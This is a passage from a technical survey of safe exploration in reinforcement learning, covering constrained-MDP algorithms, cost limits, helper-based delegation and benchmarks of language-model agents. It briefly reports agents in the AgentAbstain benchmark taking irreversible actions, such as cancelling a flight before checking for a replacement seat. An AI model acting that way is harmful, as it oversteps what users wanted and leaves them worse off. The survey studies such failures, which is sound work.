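2. Overestimate the cost of every state–action pair by adding a penalty that shrinks as the agent gains experience of the pair.
3. Overestimate its reward in the same way, with a larger bonus.
4. Compute the overestimated cost of the safe policy. If it is at least halfway from $c^0$ to the limit, run the safe policy.
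5. Otherwise, consider all policies whose overestimated cost is within the limit, and run the one with the highest overestimated reward.

If the limit is 10 and the safe policy costs 6, the agent runs the safe policy until the overestimate of that policy's cost drops below 8. The gap between 8 and 10 leaves room for policies that differ slightly from the safe one. These policies occasionally visit unfamiliar state–action pairs, which reduces the penalties there and brings the overestimated costs of more policies within the limit.

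The penalty on cost is $(1+H|S|)\beta$, where $\beta=\sqrt{Z/N}$ after $N$ visits to the state-action pair at that step of the episode, and $Z=\ln(16|S|^2|A|HK/\delta)$. The 1 covers the error in the estimated cost. The $H|S|$ term covers errors in the transition probabilities, since each of the $|S|$ probabilities could be wrong by up to $\beta$, and each error could change the later cost by up to $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals are correct, so no policy's true cost exceeds its overestimated cost, and every policy the agent runs meets the limit.

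Overestimating costs could exclude the restricted optimum, which often has an expected cost right at the limit. The proof deals with this by mixing the restricted optimum with enough of the safe policy to pass the cautious test. The mixture earns less than the optimum, but the reward bonus is large enough to make up the difference on paper. The agent therefore always runs a policy that looks at least as good as the restricted optimum, and its regret can come only from overestimates, which shrink with experience. The regret is at most of order

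$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{\tau-c^0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K}\right),$$

plus a term that hardly grows with $K$. The bound gets worse as the safe policy's cost approaches the limit.

The penalties are very large in practice. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, training lasts a billion episodes, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Even if the safe policy follows the same path every time, its overestimated cost takes about 143 million episodes to fall from 20 or more to 8. Until then, the agent learns nothing about any other path.

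Bura and colleagues observed this problem when they implemented OptPess-LP. They call its performance "singularly bad" because it ran the safe policy for long stretches and its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. Their own algorithm, DOPE, makes the same assumptions and also guarantees zero violation with high probability. In addition to a reward bonus, it uses a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, which gives the agent more reason to explore despite the cost penalties. Its regret bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$, or 10 for 100 states, and it easily outperformed the earlier algorithms in simulations.

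DOPE's intervals for the transition probabilities probably help too, because they narrow much faster when an action nearly always has the same outcome. On the fixed path in the example, DOPE's penalty would take about 340,000 episodes, instead of 143 million, to fall to the level OptPess-LP needs.

### Mixing a safe policy with a riskier one

An agent can also start exploring at once by using the safe policy in only some episodes. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, toss a weighted coin before each episode to decide whether to run the safe policy or a candidate, and then follow the chosen policy to the end. If the candidate's cost is at most $u$, where $u$ is above the limit, the agent can choose it with probability

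$$\frac{\tau-c^0}{u-c^0}.$$

With a limit of 10, a safe policy that costs 6 and a candidate that costs at most 14, this is $4/8$, so the agent can use the candidate half the time. The expected cost is then at most $0.5\times6+0.5\times14=10$. The share grows as the agent learns more about the candidate:

| Highest plausible cost of the candidate | Share of episodes that can use it |
|---|---|
| 20 (nothing known) | 29% |
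| 14 | 50% |
| 12 | 67% |
| 10 or less | 100% |

In an episode of 20 steps, no policy can cost more than 20, so the agent can run a completely unknown policy 29 per cent of the time from the first episode.

The expected cost is within the limit only when calculated before the coin toss. If the candidate policy's true expected cost is 14, half of all episodes follow a policy that is 4 units over the limit, and a single episode could have a cost as high as 20. In a thousand episodes, the agent runs the candidate about 500 times, yet its strict violation is zero because the measure treats the coin toss and the two policies as one randomised policy.

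The strict measure therefore prevents cancellation between episodes but still allows it between the possible outcomes of one episode. The agent that alternates between policies A and B has a strict violation of 2,500 after a thousand episodes. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between them for each episode has a strict violation of zero, although it uses policy A as often in the long run. "Zero violation" in these papers means that the expected cost of every episode is within the limit. A designer who needs the actual cost of every episode to stay within the limit has to restrict something else, such as the probability of a high-cost episode.

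If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, Li and colleagues have it run the policy until the average observed cost is clearly below the limit. With 20 steps per episode, a true cost 4 below the limit and a billion episodes of training, this takes at most about 5,000 episodes.

### Learning without a known safe policy

If the agent knows only that some safe policy exists, it may have to break the limit while it looks for one. Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual. It penalizes cost and also tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks over time. The designer has to know a cost below the limit that some policy can achieve. The total violation then stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

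The signed measure weakens this result, because the agent can break the limit in early episodes and make up for it with extra caution later. The constant is also so large that, in the example with 10 states, the analysis guarantees that the tightened problem has a solution only after about 170 billion episodes.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026) obtain a nearly constant bound on strict violation in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. A strict bound requires the margin to exceed the error in almost every episode, whereas for a signed bound it is enough that the margins add up to more than the errors over the whole of training. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, therefore reduces the margin slowly, in proportion to $k^{-1/6}$ at episode $k$. It also adds terms that discourage abrupt changes in the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, because swings like those between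 policies A and B would produce errors larger than the margin.

The slow schedule reduces reward, since a wider margin excludes better policies. Adding up margins of size $k^{-1/6}$ over $K$ episodes gives a total of order $K^{5/6}$, and the strict regret grows at this rate. To halve its average loss per episode, the agent needs 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a rate of $\sqrt K$. However, the slow schedule allows the theory to cover the policy the agent is using late in training, not just the average over all its policies. With suitable settings, this policy is near-optimal and meets the limit exactly. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* also gives a guarantee for the latest policy, but allows strict violation to grow as $K^{0.93}$.

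FlexDOME does not need to know a safe policy, but it takes as input the Slater gap, the distance by which some policy stays within the limit. It uses this gap to set the largest penalty it may apply for violations. The experiments used random CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, with five runs for each setting. FlexDOME's violation per episode stayed close to zero, while the violations of two competing algorithms oscillated and kept adding up. However, the researchers multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to speed up learning, so the experiments support the general design but do not test the schedule in the theorem.

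Li and colleagues instead first run an estimation phase to find a safe policy. One algorithm chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while a second shifts weight towards the cost whose limit those policies are furthest from meeting. The phase ends when the observed costs are so far below every limit that the gap is unlikely to be luck. The agent then treats picking at random from all the policies it has run so far as its known safe policy.

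With high probability, the agent violates the limits only during this phase, so the total strict violation is constant. The length of the phase depends on the largest margin any policy can achieve. If that margin is 4 in the example with 10 states, the bound on its length is about 4 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The method is designed for several objectives, such as speed and low energy use. It looks for a policy that no other safe policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. A designer can state the preferred trade-off beforehand, or let the agent explore first and then compute a policy for any trade-off from the same data. The method obtains the final policy by averaging the visit frequencies of all the policies run after the estimation phase. Each of these policies meets the limits, and the limits are linear in the frequencies, so the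 final policy meets them too. The final policy's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

With only one objective, these results imply strict regret of order $\sqrt K$ and constant strict violation, a better rate than FlexDOME's. FlexDOME still has the advantage that its guarantee covers the latest policy. Each update also requires less computation than in Li and colleagues' method, which solves a convex optimisation problem in every episode.

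### Large state spaces and limits at each step

The linear programme has an unknown for every state, action and step, so it becomes impractical when there are very many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a small number $d$ of features is enough to describe how values depend on states and actions. Its algorithm's computing time depends on $d$, not on the number of states. With high probability, the algorithm meets the limit in every episode, and its regret is of order $\xi^{-1}\sqrt{d^5H^8K}$, where $\xi$ is the margin by which a known safe policy meets the limit. The best earlier algorithm for this setting could violate the limit, and its computing time grew as $K^H$, which is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps.

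The agent again starts by using the safe policy, but only in episodes where it is too uncertain about that policy's outcome. Kitamura and colleagues first prove, for a simpler problem with one-step episodes, that the number of episodes using the safe policy grows only logarithmically with $K$. Once the agent is confident enough, it uses a randomised policy with an adjustable balance between optimism about reward and caution about cost. It finds a suitable balance by repeatedly halving the range of possible settings, which replaces the linear programme.

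A limit on total expected cost can also allow a single dangerous step. Two steps with expected costs of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same total as two steps of 0.5 each, but a limit of 0.5 per step would rule out the step of 0.9. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies per-step limits when the agent knows no safe policy, assuming only that one exists.

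Their definition of a safe action resembles the winning region of a classical shield. An action is safe if its expected cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to has a safe action. Unlike in classical shielding, the agent does not know the costs or transitions in advance. Their algorithm, SVAE, starts with every action as a candidate and removes an action once its cost is clearly too high or the agent has seen it lead to a state with no candidates left. The agent therefore has to take some unsafe actions to identify them. The strict violation grows as $\sqrt K$ at worst, and only logarithmically if every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount.

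The restriction can also make learning easier. If the safe actions avoid the parts of the environment where outcomes are random, the agent has less noise to average out. When safe policies always earn the same total, regret grows only logarithmically for a given environment. But this regret is signed, so reward from unsafe actions can offset losses elsewhere.

The table compares the assumptions and rates of these algorithms. All the guarantees hold with high probability.

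| Work | Limit applies to | Known in advance | Violation during learning | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | Each episode | Safe policy and its cost | None | $\sqrt K$ |
| Bura and colleagues, DOPE | Each episode | Safe policy and its cost | None | $\sqrt K$ |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Each episode | Safe policy, its margin and suitable features | None | $\sqrt K$ |
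| Zuo and colleagues, FlexDOME | Each episode | Slater gap | Nearly constant (strict) | $K^{5/6}$ |
| Zuo and colleagues, SVAE | Each step | That a safe policy exists | $\sqrt K$ at worst (strict) | $\sqrt K$ at worst |
| Li and colleagues, with a safe policy | Each episode or step | Safe policy | None | Final gap of $1/\sqrt K$ |
| Li and colleagues, without one | Each episode or step | That a safe policy exists | Constant (strict) | Final gap of $1/\sqrt K$ |

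### Exploring when nothing resets the agent

All these algorithms assume that the agent returns to a starting state after every episode. A robot that operates continuously has no such reset, so it has to find its own way back from unfamiliar places. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, propose an algorithm for this setting that limits the expected discounted cost over the agent's whole future.

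E4 counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. It then switches between several modes of behaviour:

- If the agent is in a known state and has a near-optimal policy from there, it follows that policy.
- If it has no such policy, it follows an exploration policy that heads for unknown states.
- In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there, which builds up evidence about all of them evenly.
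- If staying longer might break the cost limit, it follows an escape policy that returns to known states as quickly as possible.

Suppose the agent can incur at most 10 units of cost during a visit to unknown states, and each step there could add 1. If the escape route could add up to 6 units, the agent can explore for 4 steps before it has to turn back. This calculation ignores discounting. The full method also sets separate budgets for known and unknown states and reduces them to allow for errors in the model.

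Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, E4 finds a near-optimal policy within the limit after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the required accuracy and the length of the horizon. They also prove that the agent's expected cost stays within the limit while it learns. The escape policy has to work for every set of transition probabilities that the agent considers possible. If the agent knows nothing about an unknown state, it might never be able to leave, so no escape policy can guarantee a return. The designer therefore has to supply prior knowledge of how unknown states behave. The proof also requires that some policy can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps, which excludes states such as the bottom of a crater.

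### Keeping reward above a baseline

The performance floor studied by Garcelon and colleagues is closely related to a cost limit, but it constrains reward instead of cost, and the baseline serves as the safe policy. An agent with a performance floor can build up surplus reward before taking risks, whereas Li and colleagues balance the safe policy against a riskier one by choosing between them at random.

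Suppose again that the baseline earns 100 per episode and the floor is 90 per cent of that. Each baseline episode puts the agent 10 points further above the floor. A candidate with a guaranteed expected reward of at least 40 could fall 50 points short of the 90 required for its episode. The agent can try it after five baseline episodes, because $5\times100+40=540$, which is exactly 90 per cent of the 600 that the baseline would earn in six episodes. If later data raise the candidate's guaranteed reward to 80, the agent needs only one baseline episode for each trial, and at 90 it can use the candidate every time.

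The agent could try the candidate just as often, on average, by choosing it at random with probability one sixth in each episode. Its expected reward would then be $\tfrac56\times100+\tfrac16\times40=90$ in every episode, which is exactly the floor. Saving, by contrast, lets the agent plan an episode with expected reward below the floor, as long as it has already earned the surplus.

Garcelon and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, relative to the unrestricted optimum, both for fixed-length episodes and for an agent maximising average reward over an unlimited run. But *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* criticises such algorithms as too conservative to perform well in practice, since they run the baseline for many episodes to offset ordinary exploration.

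These algorithms also need a model of the environment to calculate what a new policy is certain to earn. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* gives the first regret bound for a method without a model. The method estimates the value of a new policy from episodes already completed under other policies, and gives more weight to those that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. A few episodes can receive very large weights and make the estimate unreliable, so the method caps the weights.

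## How much must be known before exploration begins

Most methods described so far start from knowledge of the environment, such as the model used to build a shield, a safe seed, or a policy known to stay within the cost limit. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge an agent needs and where it can come from, but a simple argument shows that the agent needs at least some.

### The lever argument

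An agent earns half a point per step from a machine with a lever that nobody has pulled. Pulling the lever permanently raises the reward to 1 point per step in the good environment and permanently cuts it to zero in the bad one. The two environments look identical until the agent pulls the lever, so it cannot learn from its own experience which one it is in without risking the permanent loss. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes this argument with two environments in which a harmless action and a ruinous one swap places. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls its version the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

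The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it must use the same rule in both to decide when to pull. The table shows how much it loses over 1,000 steps, compared with the best policy for each environment.

| Steps before the pull | Loss in the good environment | Loss in the bad environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 250 | 125 | 375 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Never pulls | 500 | 0 |

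The two losses always add up to 500. If the agent picks the moment at random, the expected losses also add up to 500, so it still loses at least 250 on average in one of the environments. Over $T$ steps, this lower bound is $T/4$. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero in both environments.

The argument rules out only a guarantee that covers both environments. Several weaker aims remain possible:

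- An agent that never pulls the lever is certain to avoid ruin. It gives up half the available reward if the environment is good.
- An agent that considers the good environment more likely than the bad one maximises its expected reward by pulling at once. This is a bet, and it may lose everything.
- If the environment resets after every episode, a bad pull costs only the rest of one episode. An agent can then try every action repeatedly, as Q-learning requires.
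- A designer can compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. After a ruinous pull every policy earns zero, so the agent counts as optimal. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to meet such a standard in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

The argument also fails if the agent can learn which environment it is in without pulling the lever, for example from a label or from a person who knows what the lever does.

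### Why trying everything ends in ruin

The lever argument concerns a single irreversible choice. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a stronger result about agents that act forever without resets. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including those whose rules change over time.

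Their theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, and let $V$ be the expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ meets the definition if, in every such environment,

$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the best value the agent can obtain from its current position. The standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still satisfy it.

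The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Under these assumptions, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to harm itself.

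The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some plan $n$ times and then stops, although the opportunity keeps returning. Now imagine an environment that matches the real one until the agent tries the plan for the $(n+1)$th time, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent never makes that try, so it sees no difference and behaves the same way in both. In the imagined environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for one that is lower by a fixed amount, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

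If an agent repeatedly tries a plan that destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its probability of surviving $N$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach optimality only on average over time, in which opportunities for destruction may continue but become increasingly rare.

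The result need not be as bad as the word "incapacitated" suggests. A chess program cannot destroy itself by any move, and Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call it incapacitated. A correct shield would likewise put destruction out of the agent's reach without harming it, but somebody has to know which actions to block.

The proof also relies on environments that change after a certain number of tries. In a finite MDP the probabilities stay fixed, so an agent that knows it is in one can learn enough about an action and stop trying it, and the theorem does not carry over directly. Persistent exploration still has a similar result. Without resets, an epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed exploration rate is certain either to enter any given trap or to reach states from which it can no longer reach that trap.

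One response is to give up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, choosing between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date will never come. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103, and another try is no longer worth losing the certain 0.5. The agent then stops exploring and may never get the better reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the theorem.

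### Leaving exploration to a helper

The other response is to let someone else take the exploratory actions. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which at each step either acts on its own beliefs or lets a mentor act. The probability that the mentor acts depends on how much the agent expects to learn from watching the mentor for various lengths of time.

They prove that this probability approaches zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but its policy must be among those that Mentee considers possible. Mentee can learn only a finite amount in total, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor.

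In a test on 10×10 grids, about one cell in five held a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over about 7 per cent of its steps to the mentor.

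The guarantee covers only exploration, during which Mentee is as safe as its mentor. Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues state that nothing guarantees its overall safety.

### Inferring safety from what an adviser might do

Kosoy gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower setting, with finitely many states and actions and a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment's transition probabilities and the policy of an advisor. At each step the agent either acts directly or lets the advisor choose the action, in which case it sees the choice and its result.

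The helper must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a long-term optimal action with probability above some $\varepsilon$. A poor helper can meet both conditions. For example, one that acts at random can qualify if every action is safe.

The algorithm works in intervals. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action directly only if the helper would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the helper. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold.

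In the lever example, suppose the helper pulls 10 per cent of the time in the good environment and never in the bad one. The agent starts with even odds and a threshold of 1 per cent. Whenever it picks the good hypothesis, it wants to pull but delegates instead, because the helper would never pull under the bad hypothesis. If the helper pulls, the agent can conclude that the environment is good. After 44 delegations without a pull, the agent discards the good hypothesis and leaves the lever alone. In the good environment, it makes this mistake about 1 per cent of the time.

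Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the environment, not the helper's policy. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ effectively looks ahead $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Its total regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of times it delegates to the helper is typically of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, an agent that looks ahead 10,000 steps would lose at most about 1,000 points out of a possible 10,000 and would typically delegate about 10 times.

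However, the constants in the regret bound are large. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and minor non-fatal mistakes, the bound is informative only if the agent looks ahead more than about 64 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The designer must also tune the algorithm to a particular discount factor. The result is valuable mainly because it proves that an agent can approach the unrestricted optimum without resets and with only occasional help.

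### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces it with an assumption about similar situations. In each round, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving all $T$ rounds, and regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

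The assumption, which they call local generalisation, is that advice for one input remains nearly as good for a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ on input $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would hold only under a description of the images that placed these two spots far apart.

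Local generalisation is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

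For instance, with a million rounds, 10,000 equal sections, $L=1$ and 1,000 requests, at least 9,000 sections never receive an answer, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025 per cent, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

The algorithm that avoids this outcome assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. A standard learning method predicts the mentor's action, using the mentor's answers to requests for help that the agent makes at random. The agent then looks for an earlier, similar input on which the mentor chose the predicted action, and asks for help if it finds none. The learning method limits how often the agent errs, and the similarity check limits the harm from each error.

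In a run of $T$ rounds with inputs described by $n$ numbers, the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests is at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret bound covers the entire run, so the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe approaches zero as the planned run gets longer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs makes about 100 errors in a million rounds, and each adds a risk of about 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. At this length, the omitted factors are large enough to make the actual bound uninformative.

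### From survival to reward

The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach from avoiding catastrophe to doing a task well, in MDPs where some states may be impossible to leave. The agent still sees only the mentor's answers, but regret now compares the mentor's total reward in one run with the agent's total reward in a separate run. If the agent ruins itself at the start, all the reward it can no longer earn therefore counts toward its regret.

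The agent loses a lot of reward only if its actions take it to worse states than the mentor would have reached. If the total chance of this is a small $\delta$, the expected loss is at most about $\delta T$, since each step is worth at most 1. Plaut and colleagues use this link between survival and reward to prove that any algorithm with vanishing regret in the catastrophe problem also has slowly growing regret in the MDP. Both the lost reward and the number of requests are at most of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

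The amount of help required rises quickly with the number of dimensions. The table shows the order of magnitude of the bounds on help requests over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Survival only, 2024 paper | Survival and reward, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

In a ten-dimensional space, the agent may have to ask the mentor on more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are then "only barely sublinear", and suggest starting from recorded data so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space.

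The problem is much easier in an environment with few states. If the mentor always takes the same action in the same state, the agent can ask the first time it reaches each state and copy the answer from then on, which gives it exactly the same expected reward as the mentor. The theory of similar situations matters when there are too many states to ask about each one, or when the agent never sees the same state twice.

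Copying a mentor also limits the performance that can be guaranteed. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy guarantees near-optimal reward even with a mediocre helper, but requires a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

### A safe action in place of a helper

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that a helper may be unavailable, or too expensive when there are many systems to supervise. In their model, the agent can always abstain and receive zero. If it commits to acting, it earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The reward for committing changes gradually with the input, and committing is known to be worthwhile on one familiar input.

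An agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed, so the lever problem returns on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every input in a run of $T$ rounds lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 each time, or it might lose about $LT$ at the first attempt. The agent cannot tell which is true before committing, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can do well in both cases. They also show that always committing on the first input can give an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough.

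Their algorithm commits only within a region around the familiar input, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows that doing so causes harm. If inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero. So a safe action can replace the helper if the agent sees enough familiar inputs to learn from. However, the model has no states that the agent's actions can change. A car on a motorway can't just do nothing, because stopping there is also dangerous.

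### What each family of methods takes as given

The methods differ mainly in where they obtain the information that distinguishes a good lever from a bad one.

| Method | Possible transitions | Their probabilities | Safe start | Smoothness | Safe policy or action | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's supervisor | only to test coverage | no | no | no | no | no |
| Classical shield | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
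| Risk-budget shield | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Robust risk-budget shield | yes, or a minimum probability | estimated from samples | yes | no | no | no |
| Expanding a certified set | yes, with one outcome per action | not needed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Zero violation of a cost limit | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Kosoy | finite list of hypotheses | finite list of hypotheses | no | no | no | yes |
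| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Liaw and Plaut | not applicable | not applicable | no | yes | yes | no |

Chen's supervisor needs no information about what the lever does to stop an agent from pulling it twice in a row. But if a single pull is fatal, the designer has to know this in advance and forbid it.

The zero-violation methods also rely on resets, which the table omits. They must observe the costs as well, as Plaut and colleagues note in the 2024 paper. Kosoy and the later paper by Plaut and colleagues do not need resets, and removing that need is a large part of what the helper provides.

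*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests ordinary learning without resets. A simulated agent had to steer past a region that pulled it in. As the benchmark's irreversibility setting rose from 0 to 0.25, the share of attempts in which the agent got trapped rose from zero to 63 per cent, and at the highest setting it reached 93 per cent. At 0.25, a shield that accounted for reversibility reduced this figure to zero and doubled the success rate to 50 per cent. Directing exploration towards states relevant to the task helped much less, since routes to high reward often passed through the trap. The test used only eight training runs per setting and one task.

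### Which assumptions can be checked in advance

A shield blocks actions that could break the behavioural limits, and its guarantee depends on a complete list of possible transitions. A designer can sometimes prove which transitions are possible, for example when the environment is itself a program. In a physical system, observations can reveal a missing transition but can't prove that the list is complete. If a missing transition could lead to a violation, the shield's guarantee fails without warning.

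Transition probabilities are easier to check if someone has already sampled the dangerous actions. Errors in them also do more gradual damage. If the model's risk estimate is 0.001 too low at each step, its estimate of the total risk over 100 steps can be about 0.1 too low.

An engineer can usually confirm by inspection that a starting state is safe, but a smoothness constant is much harder to verify using only data from safe states. The agent in the work of Plaut and colleagues doesn't need to know $L$, but its similarity check relies on another assumption that is hard to verify, that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists.

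A safe policy or a helper may already have a record from normal operation, but even a clean record is limited evidence of safety. If a helper has made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, a risk of up to 0.3 per cent per decision is still plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level. At 0.3 per cent, the next 1,000 decisions would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one disaster. The record also comes mostly from familiar situations, whereas the agent asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

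When the helper is unreliable, learning from it can multiply the harm. Suppose the helper takes an action with a 1 per cent risk of ruin and no harm results. Under Kosoy's algorithm, the agent may conclude that the action is safe and repeat it. Over 300 repetitions, the chance of ruin is about 95 per cent. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. Their guarantee therefore still holds when the mentor's policy is likely to end in catastrophe, but the agent's policy is then likely to end in catastrophe too.

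Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who chooses actions over one who vetoes the agent's choices, unless the mentor can reliably recognise danger. A person may never carry out a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions because it would not occur to them, but they may fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it.

Giving the agent a helper therefore doesn't refute the lever argument. Kosoy says that overcoming this problem clearly requires prior knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues say that their work is not immune to it. They claim that knowledge is often easier to obtain from a person than from a formal model. This is plausible for surgery or driving, where experts already supervise, but less so for a task that nobody has done before.

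### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

The theorems about helpers assume that the agent asks for help at the right moments. Two 2026 benchmarks test related abilities in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. Agents score only if they handle both tasks correctly, so an agent choosing at random between acting and refusing could score at most 25 per cent.

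The best of 17 models scored 59.5 per cent, and 13 scored below 50 per cent. Some agents took an irreversible action before they noticed a reason not to. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat was available. Unlike the agent with the lever, they could have checked this beforehand without risk.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated human for these details. Four leading models asked for 14 to 61 per cent of them in the database tasks and 24 to 36 per cent in the programming tasks. When one model could read a database task but not inspect the database, the share it asked for fell from 61 to 11 per cent, which indicates that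 agents discover many gaps only after they start work.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that an agent can recognise when it needs help. They do not test the theorems, whose algorithms use a fixed calculation to decide when to ask. A wrong guess in HiL-Bench also spoils only one task and causes no lasting harm. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may do better. Recognising the need for help also seems to be trainable. After reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions, a smaller model in the HiL-Bench study asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

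Allowing an agent to quit may also help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), explicitly giving language-model agents this option made them substantially safer on a benchmark of simulated tool use, with little loss of helpfulness. Quitting corresponds to the safe action in Liaw and Plaut's model, and is useful only if the agent quits before doing something irreversible.

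## Whether the learned policy obeys once the restriction is removed

An agent can obey a rule throughout learning and still learn a policy that breaks it. Chen wants the agent to learn the policy that would be best without the rule, and that policy may well break it. Raman and colleagues, like most designers of shields, want the best policy that obeys the rule. The difference becomes visible when somebody switches off the supervisor or shield.

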